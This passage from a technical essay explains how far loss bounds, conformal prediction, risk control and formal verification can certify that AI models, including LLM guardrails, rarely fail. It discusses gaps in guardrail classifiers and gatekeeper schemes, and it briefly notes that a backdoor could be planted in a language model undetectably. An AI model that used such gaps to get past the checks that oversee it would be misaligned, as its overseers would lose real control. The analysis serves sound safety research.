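Scores on particular tasks are harder to forecast from the loss, although performance on most tasks improves steadily as the loss falls. Lotfi and colleagues studied GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights and found a 97.9% correlation between an approximation of the loss in their token-level bound and average accuracy on several tasks. But this result covers only one family of old models, and a correlation among existing models is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. An average can also hide large errors on individual tasks.

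One reason for such errors is that many tasks require the whole answer to be right. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability $q$. Raising $q$ from 90% to 99% lowers the loss on those tokens by only about 0.1 nats per token but raises the score from 12% to 82%. If such tokens are a small part of the training text, the average loss hardly changes. A forecaster would need to know $q$ for this task, which the overall scaling law doesn't provide.

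Post-training further weakens the link between pre-training loss and performance. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the guaranteed accuracy after fine-tuning was 9–51% above the accuracy of the base model, although a forecast of pre-training loss would have been the same for both because they came from the same pre-training run. METR's forecasts of time horizons avoid this problem by extrapolating task results directly, but they too depend on a trend continuing.

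### One failure in a million

Suppose a language model incurs the largest possible loss on one token in a million. In Finzi's typical case, smoothing caps the loss at about 13 nats, so these tokens add 0.000013 nats to the average. The slack of 1.8 nats is more than 100,000 times as large. Even a scaling-law forecast accurate to a hundredth of a nat would be more than 700 times too coarse to detect them. Next-token loss also doesn't measure harm, since a harmful answer that closely resembles the training text can have a low loss.

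A bound on the share of harmful outputs avoids this last problem but still needs an enormous number of cases. For a single model chosen in advance, the slack at 95% confidence is $\sqrt{3/(2n)}$. Reducing it to one in a million requires

$$n=\frac{3}{2\times(10^{-6})^2}=1.5\times10^{12},$$

or 1.5 trillion independent cases.

This seems to contradict the rule of three, which needs only three million clean tests for the same limit. The difference is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible random variation, which occurs at an error rate near 50%. When errors are rare, their observed share varies much less. A sharper inequality uses the divergence between the observed error $q$ and the true error $p$:

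$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;c,\qquad c=\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}.$$

If $q=0$, the left side is $-\ln(1-p)$, and the limit on $p$ is approximately $c$. The simpler bound gives $\sqrt{c/2}$, which is far larger when $c$ is small, as Dziugaite and Roy point out. With no observed errors, the limit therefore shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The number of cases needed for a slack or limit of one in a million is then:

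| What the bound covers | Slack shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ | No observed errors |
|---|---|---|
| A model fixed before a fresh test | 1.5 trillion | 3 million |
| A judge with an 80-bit description, on its own training data | 34 trillion | 67 million |
| LLaMA2-70B at 2 bits per weight, on its own training data | $5\times10^{22}$ | $10^{17}$ |

The faster rate requires an error count of zero or very close to it. If a model gets 10% of its cases wrong, determining its error rate to within one in a million requires more than 500 billion fresh cases. Testers can count harmful outputs separately from ordinary mistakes, and that count may well be zero. But for a large language model, the description length still raises the requirement to $10^{17}$ cases, about 80,000 times the 1.2 trillion tokens in the dataset.

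### Explaining or certifying

Many researchers who work on these bounds would reply that they never aimed to certify rare failures. Finzi and colleagues say they want high-level understanding, and Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise. As Lamb and colleagues argue, a held-out test offers little insight into why a model generalises, because its result depends only on the held-out error and the number of cases.

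Compression bounds have produced such insights. Qiu and colleagues found that, at the same loss, larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, their bound was best after about one pass, then worsened as the model began to memorise. Lotfi and colleagues got looser bounds when they shuffled the words in GPT-2's training text, which suggests that the tighter bounds for the original text depend partly on what the model learns from word order.

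The reply is convincing for work of this kind, but some of the newest papers do propose certificates. Zhu and colleagues want developers to obtain a guaranteed accuracy before release, and Lamb and colleagues want guarantees for judges in safety-critical use. Their bounds are then alternatives to methods that use held-out data, such as conformal methods. Lamb and colleagues argue for compression mainly because safety data are scarce and compression lets developers train on all of them.

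Even so, compression isn't clearly better than setting aside some cases as a test. On the smallest dataset, with 792 cases, the simple formula gives the 80-bit judge a slack of about 21 percentage points. Setting aside half the cases would reduce the slack to about 6 points but would leave only 396 for training. On the dataset with 300,567 cases, setting aside a tenth would give a slack of 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for compression. With a test set, the developer could also use standard LoRA, whose judges had error rates on new cases 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than those of the compressed judges.

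## Can the error rate be capped without knowing the data distribution?

Conformal prediction can cap the error rate whatever distribution the data come from, but only on average over all inputs. It uses labelled cases to set a threshold for a model's answers that keeps the error rate under a chosen cap. It treats the model as a black box, so it needs neither the weights nor a short description of them. However, the model can still fail every time on some inputs while its average error rate stays under the cap, and a cap of one in a million requires about a million labelled cases.

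### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe its most widely used form, split conformal prediction, in four steps:

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when, according to the model, answer $y$ fits input $x$ badly. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability it gives to $y$.
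2. Take $n$ labelled cases that the model has not seen in training, called the calibration set, and compute the score of the right answer in each.
3. Sort these scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every answer with a score of at most $q$.

The output is a set of answers, and an error means that the right answer is not in it.

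Suppose a classifier sorts customer messages into four categories, and the allowed error rate is 10%. Someone labels 19 messages, and the scores of the right categories, in order, are

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.55, 0.64, 0.72, 0.91.

Here $k=20\times0.9=18$, so the threshold is 0.72, and the system outputs every category with a probability of at least 28%. If the classifier gives a new message 55% for billing, 31% for returns, 10% for delivery and 4% for technical problems, the output is "billing or returns". If it gives 93% for billing, the output is "billing" alone. If no category reaches 28%, the output is an empty set, which always counts as an error.

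The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every order of the $n+1$ cases (the calibration cases and the new one) is equally likely, so the order carries no information. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list. It is at most $q$ exactly when it takes one of the first $k$ places, so

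$$\Pr(\text{right answer is in the set})=\Pr(s_{\text{new}}\le q)=\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the example this is 18/20, or exactly 90%. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a bad model produces less useful sets. If the scores are random noise, the method returns a random selection of categories large enough to include the right one 90% of the time.

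The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer usually has only one. The true coverage for a given calibration set is the share of new cases whose prediction set contains the right answer. If the cases are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties, this coverage varies across calibration sets of size $n$ according to a $\text{Beta}(n+1-l,\,l)$ distribution, where $l=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$. With 19 messages, the true error rate has an 8% chance of being above 20%. With 1,000, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 sufficient for most purposes.

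### Other losses, and a stated confidence

Some errors are worse than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss with a known maximum $B$, provided that the loss never rises as a setting $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$, the method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

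$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$.

To see why, suppose we also knew the new case's loss and picked the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss over all $n+1$ cases at or below $\alpha$. That choice doesn't depend on the order of the cases, so by exchangeability the new case's expected loss equals the expected average, which is at most $\alpha$. The actual method replaces the unknown loss with its maximum $B$, so its setting is at least as cautious and its loss is no higher.

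One of their tests used a network that marks polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. For a cap of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the formula requires an average calibration loss of at most 9.91%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the network missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average, just under the 10% cap.

The guarantee fails if the loss can increase when the threshold gets stricter, and the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to $B$. The error rate among the questions a model answers is one such loss, because a stricter threshold can remove proportionally more right answers than wrong ones.

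Learn then Test, a framework that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced, has no such restriction. It also makes a different promise,

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

where $R(\hat\lambda)$ is the true risk at the chosen setting. With $\delta=0.05$, the developer can be 95% confident in the system as calibrated, in the same sense as with a Clopper-Pearson limit. In exchange, the calibration cases must be i.i.d., a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

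The framework treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis that the risk is too high, and it keeps only the settings for which a test on the calibration data rejects that hypothesis. For a loss between 0 and 1, a simple p-value is $e^{-2n(\alpha-\hat R)^2}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, $\alpha$ is the cap, and $\hat R$ is the average calibration loss, which must be below $\alpha$. With 1,000 cases and a 10% cap, an observed loss of 6% gives a p-value of 0.041, which is low enough to keep a single setting at 95% confidence. With 100 settings, the simplest correction divides the 5% p-value threshold by 100, so the observed loss must fall to 3.8%. Developers can avoid that correction by testing the settings in an order fixed in advance, usually from the most cautious down, and stopping at the first failure.

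### Filtering a language model's claims

A chatbot has too many possible answers to list as a set, so researchers apply the same mathematics to decisions about an answer, such as which claims to delete or whether to reply.

Chen, Chen and colleagues studied claim filtering for models that answer from a reference text in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026). A program splits each answer into single claims, and a scorer rates how well the reference supports each one. For each calibration question, they found the lowest threshold above which all claims were true. They used the conformal quantile of these thresholds to filter new answers, so that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every claim left in a new answer is true.

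They tested the filter on biographies, competition mathematics and questions from search engines. At strict targets it often left nothing useful, and an empty answer counts as factual. Rehman (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, found the same trade-off with GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. Stricter targets gave better-supported answers but left fewer claims and more empty answers.

The guarantee also depended on calibrating with answers similar to those being filtered. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on 50 human-annotated claims from GPT-4 and then filtered Qwen3-4B's answers, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Planting plausible false claims in the test answers had the same effect. Planting enough of them in the calibration answers brought factuality back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

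In the last step of this design, a language model merges the surviving claims into a paragraph. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this step can reintroduce fabricated claims, so the guarantee covers the list of claims but not necessarily the text the user reads.

### The price in refusals

For a model that may decline to answer, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest possible price. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, $\alpha$ the target for the answers it gives, and $a$ the share of questions it answers. The answered questions contribute at most $\alpha a$ to $\mu$ and the refused ones at most $1-a$, so $\mu\le\alpha a+(1-a)$, which means that

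$$\text{share refused}=1-a\;\ge\;\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

A model with a 24% error rate must refuse at least 15.6% of questions to get the error rate on those it answers down to 10%. A model with a 42% error rate must refuse at least 35.6%.

By this formula, a model that is wrong 1% of the time could reach one error in a million by refusing about 1% of questions, but only if its score ranks every wrong answer below every right one. If the score carries no information about errors, the model can meet such a target only by refusing every question. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 5% to 20%. The most successful of three statistical tests could certify only 80 of the combinations. Kotte used open models with 3 to 72 billion weights, so stronger models with lower error rates would probably pass more often.

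Buyers of such a system need to know which error rate is capped. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model answers and is wrong from the chance that it is wrong given that it answers. A model that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 10% cap on the first, but 50% of the answers its users get are wrong.

The certified risk also depends on which labels define an error. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes this point about models that translate questions into database queries.

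### Capping the worst tenth

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) addressed harm instead of factual errors. They capped the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst share of cases, such as the most toxic 10% of responses. They drew 10,000 prompts, generated 40 responses to each with Llama 2 7B, and used 60% of the prompts for calibration. In use, the system samples responses until one has an automated toxicity score below the calibrated threshold, or it declines to answer.

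The measured CVaR on the remaining prompts stayed under the target for targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. The "human" ratings came from a toxicity classifier, and the automated scores came from a deliberately biased version of it. Sampling took more computation when the ratings and scores agreed less. The guarantee for the variant that used the least computation, out of three, holds only in the limit of very many calibration prompts.

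The "tail" here is the worst 10% of responses, which is far more than one in a million. If those responses are allowed to average 0.15, up to 1.5% of all responses could have the maximum toxicity of 1. A one-in-a-million response with a score of 1 adds at most 0.00001 to this CVaR, which is far too little to notice.

### Guarantees for one person or one prompt

The conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, the 90% guarantee still holds. Similarly, a 1% cap on harmful outputs allows a chatbot to fail every time on 1% of inputs.

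Conditional coverage would require the cap to hold for each individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier theorem that rules out a useful guarantee of this kind when inputs vary continuously. Any method that predicts a numerical range and guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution must give ranges of infinite expected length. This is because the calibration set almost certainly contains no case with exactly the same input as a new case, and without further assumptions, the right answer for the new input could be far from the answers for similar inputs.

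Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. Capping the overall error rate at $\alpha\delta$ achieves this, because a group of that size with an error rate above $\alpha$ would by itself push the overall rate above $\alpha\delta$. They proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. To be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, a method must in effect be right 99.5% of the time overall. To cap the error rate at 1% in every group as rare as one query in a million, it would have to cap the overall rate at one in 100 million.

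Capping the error rate is much easier for groups that developers name in advance, because they can calibrate each one separately. A 1% cap in each of 50 languages needs at least 99 labelled cases per language, or 4,950 in all. Separate calibration doesn't help with a dangerous group of prompts that nobody has thought of.

### A million cases for one in a million

The number 99 comes from the threshold formula. If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, then $k$ is larger than $n$, and there is no $k$-th smallest score. The threshold becomes infinite, and the method returns every possible answer, which always includes the correct one but is not useful. The smallest usable calibration set therefore has $1/\alpha-1$ cases, and its threshold is the highest score in the set.

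With so few cases, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true error rate is above the cap, because the guarantee only averages over calibration sets. For 95% confidence with the same threshold rule, developers need about three times as many cases, as in the rule of three:

| Allowed error rate | Fewest cases for an average cap | Fewest cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
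| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3.0 million |

Conformal methods therefore can't eliminate the work of testing for rare failures, and they may add to it, since each calibration case needs an accurate label.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, get finite ranges from smaller calibration sets by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it beyond the data. They apply the method to flood forecasts, where regulators may demand very high confidence. The cap no longer holds for every distribution, because it depends on how well the curve describes unobserved scores.

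### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

If the inputs change after calibration, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the proof fails. Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes by a known amount but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a hospital calibrates on scans half from infants and half from adults, but then uses the system on 5% infants and 95% adults. If the hospital gives each infant calibration scan a weight of 0.1 and each adult calibration scan a weight of 1.9, the original cap applies again.

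For other changes, the loss of coverage has a limit. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the total variation distance between calibration case $i$ and the new case, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that their distributions give to any event. With weights $\tilde w_i$ fixed in advance,

$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-2\sum_i\tilde w_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

If every $\epsilon_i$ is 0.01, a 5% cap rises to about 7%, which may be acceptable, but a cap of one in a million rises to about 2%. In practice nobody knows the $\epsilon_i$ exactly, so developers give recent cases more weight and hope the distribution changes slowly.

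Online methods adjust the threshold after each outcome to keep the long-run average error near the target. They require feedback on whether earlier answers were right, and they guarantee nothing about the next answer. In Kotte's tests, one such method, adaptive conformal inference, reduced violations of the target from 60% to 4% under gradual change. It failed on 14 of 16 abrupt switches between datasets, where the model's basic error rate was above the target. The update formula that Kotte prints loosens the threshold after an error instead of tightening it. Unless that is a misprint, other versions may do better.

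### Choosing an error rate of 1% or 5%

An ordinary test only measures a model's error rate, whereas conformal calibration lets a developer choose a cap on it, in exchange for more refusals, more deleted claims or longer lists of answers. At a million queries a day, a 1% cap still allows 10,000 errors a day, so the method suits tasks in which people can notice and correct a single mistake.

At such rates the method needs little labelled data. With 1,000 labelled cases and a 5% cap, the true error rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%. A developer who wants more certainty can use Learn then Test. When a new model version comes out, the developer can run it on the same questions, grade the answers and set a new threshold without retraining. The cap is equally valid for a commercial model with secret weights and a small open classifier, provided that new cases resemble the calibration set.

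## Can a network be proved never to fail?

Formal verification can prove that a network obeys a stated rule on every input in a defined set. The proof needs no test cases, input distribution or confidence level. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, now succeed on many small networks and a few large image classifiers, but for language models they have proved only narrow properties. A chatbot that samples from the full softmax gives every text a nonzero probability, so a proof can at most put an upper bound on the probability of harmful text, and only for a definition of harm that a computer can check.

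### A proof by hand

A verification problem consists of a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$. The claim to prove is

$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every }x\in X.$$

The set $X$ is usually far too large to test every input. It might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. A verifier therefore works with ranges of inputs at once.

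Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Each neuron applies the ReLU, the rule that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, so is $-x$.
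2. The ReLU raises the lower end of each range to zero, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum $y$ is therefore between 0 and 2.

The limit of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The network computes the absolute value of $x$, which is never above 1 here. The method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as unrelated, so it allows both to equal 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. These losses of precision build up in deep networks. If every layer made the range twice as wide as necessary, ten layers would make it 1,024 times as wide as necessary.

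Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is between 0 and 1. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so $y$ is at most 1.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line in $x$. Between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. The two lines sum to 1, so this proves the claim without splitting. The best current verifiers compute linear bounds like these and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

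*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes a theorem showing that for any network with loose interval bounds, there is another with nearly the same behaviour whose interval bounds are precise. However, building that other network is likely to take exponentially long.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU neuron is either active and passes its value on, or inactive and returns zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

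No known method avoids this growth for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A network can encode a logic puzzle, with inputs of 0 for false and 1 for true. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\,1-a-b-c)$ returns 1 if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all false and 0 otherwise, so it detects a violation of the condition "$a$ or $b$ or $c$". With one such neuron per condition, and a few more to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, some input produces zero violations exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

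This result concerns the networks that are hardest to verify, and useful ones may be easier. Reluplex at first allows the values before and after a ReLU to be inconsistent, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues found that it could ignore many neurons.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, while earlier tools had only handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The networks take in five numbers describing the positions, courses and speeds of two aircraft, and select one of five advisories. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never advise it if the other aircraft is close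 and on a collision course.

Because the network has only five inputs, a proof can cover every situation of a given kind. The proofs don't cover faulty sensors or an aircraft that turns too slowly after receiving the right advice.

### The 2026 verification competition

Some of the original ACAS Xu problems took days to check, and the checks on others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers each settled all 186 problems in a standard set, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

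These results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were eleven teams and 24 benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

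| Network | Weights | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advisories | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after a tiny change to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
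| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. The size of the input set, the way the network was trained, and the operations it uses all matter. Transformers, the design behind language models, multiply activations together and apply softmax inside the network, and both operations are harder to bound tightly than a ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers.

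A verifier can also be wrong. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award 10 for a correct one. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect answer, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems but gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark would probably not expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the software that runs the network rounds its numbers, so their results can differ when an output is very close to the limit.

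Benchmark designers choose problems that current tools can at least attempt, and some remove the easy ones, so the 93.8% doesn't mean that verifiers can handle that share of networks in use. Each image proof also covers only small changes to one image, so a classifier with 200 such proofs can still misclassify another image.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that it is right on 66.0% even if every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classifies 57.2% correctly and is provably right on only 35.5% under changes of that size.

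### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,\Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method. If the top label has probability $p_A$ under noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same label for every input within a distance

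$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, a simpler safe radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Moving the input by a distance $d$ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case this lowers the top label's probability to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is smaller than that radius.

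The certificate is statistical because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the system has to estimate it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives $p_A\ge0.997$ with 95% confidence and a radius of about $2.75\sigma$. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about $4.5\sigma$.

Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of ImageNet photographs against any change smaller than 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attacker within this limit could change one value by almost half its range, or change all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

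*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that smoothing replaces the original classifier $f$ with a new one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to $f$ itself. The same procedure can certify failures. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the radius around the adversarial input within which the smoothed classifier is certified to keep giving the wrong label.

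### What researchers have certified for language models

*S-GBT* (2026) aims to certify that a text classifier's label stays the same when an attacker replaces any of the words in a sentence with listed synonyms. For a 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word, such a certificate covers about $10^{19}$ versions, far more than anyone could test, but it doesn't cover paraphrases that change the word order. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) computes similar certificates for film-review classifiers as the surrounding text grows without limit.

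*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certified the behaviour of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, under small changes to the numbers that encode each input token. The changes were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. The results for several layers are also not strict proofs, because they use an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor. A strict proof is possible with a slower and looser formula. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million weights, the method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, although a search found no counterexample in 90.9%.

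Researchers can also simplify a model until a proof is possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a GPT-2-scale model and replaces a mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program. It then proves several properties of the result over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, but states that this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, studied guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs for harmful text. They trained three, the largest based on Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last layer of each. They recorded the activations entering that layer for 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around them. Then they checked whether the classifier would flag every point in each box. With weights $w_i$, a constant $b$ and box limits $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest score in a box is

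$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i)+b.$$

For every classifier and every way of drawing the boxes, at least one point scored too low. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but the formula takes the worst value in every dimension at once, just as interval bounds did in the two-neuron example. Real text may never produce such a combination, and the method can't check because it can't turn a point back into text. The result therefore shows that the proof failed, but not that the filter fails on real text.

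The most direct results for large chat models concern one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes strict limits on the probability that a response passes an automated check. It builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the finished answers that pass have a total probability of 90%, and those that fail have 2%. The other 8% is unresolved, so the per-query failure probability $p(x)$ must be between 2% and 10%.

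Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text. BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling method with the same budget. Proving that failures are very rare is harder. If answers are 100 tokens long and no token has a probability above 0.9, each answer has a probability below about one in 38,000. A proof that $p(x)$ is below one in a million would then have to resolve at least 38,000 answers, and usually vastly more. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that their search order needs the fewest runs of the model for any given tolerance, so a different order wouldn't help.

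Other methods give weaker guarantees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes only a lower limit on the probability of harm for a fixed prompt, so it can prove that the prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives upper limits without access to the model's weights, but they hold only with high probability, as conformal guarantees do.

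### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scheme that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and it can use proofs without analysing the whole AI system. Above some level of risk, the developer would have to show that the system is safe. Suppose an AI system writes a control program for a power grid. The world model describes how the grid responds, the specification sets the maximum acceptable chance of a blackout, and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification under that model. A "gatekeeper" would let the program run only if the proof succeeds. The proof concerns only the program, so the AI system that wrote it could have trillions of weights.

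This answers the objection about size when the output is ordinary software, but not when the output is itself a network. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme built on these ideas, concedes that it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Ammann suggests searching instead for a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls at every step as the system moves towards a stable state. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking it is much easier. The drone controller in VNN-COMP, which has six inputs and 275 weights, is an example of this approach. A competition benchmark of safety certificates for other controllers uses networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, in which a developer could even plant a backdoor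 that no efficient check would find.

Another objection is that no adequate model of the world exists. Ammann's plan allows for models whose probabilities are themselves uncertain, and monitoring that raises an alarm when observations stop matching the model. These measures are a reasonable answer for power grids and supply chains, which engineers already model, but they help much less with a chatbot, since nobody has a reliable model of what millions of people will do with its answers.

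Harm also has no complete formal specification, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, so their guarantees apply only to harm as measured by the chosen check. Kezins and colleagues add that text lacks an equivalent of "every image within a small distance", because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Ammann proposes tools to help people state their goals and find gaps in specifications, and also proposes limiting harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. This can work where people agree on what counts as damage, such as a blackout, but it doesn't provide a rule for harmful advice.

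The £59 million programme, run by the British government research agency ARIA, has moved away from its original aim. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a round of machine-learning research just before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models would soon have many of the abilities the research was meant to develop. Ammann, now the director, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

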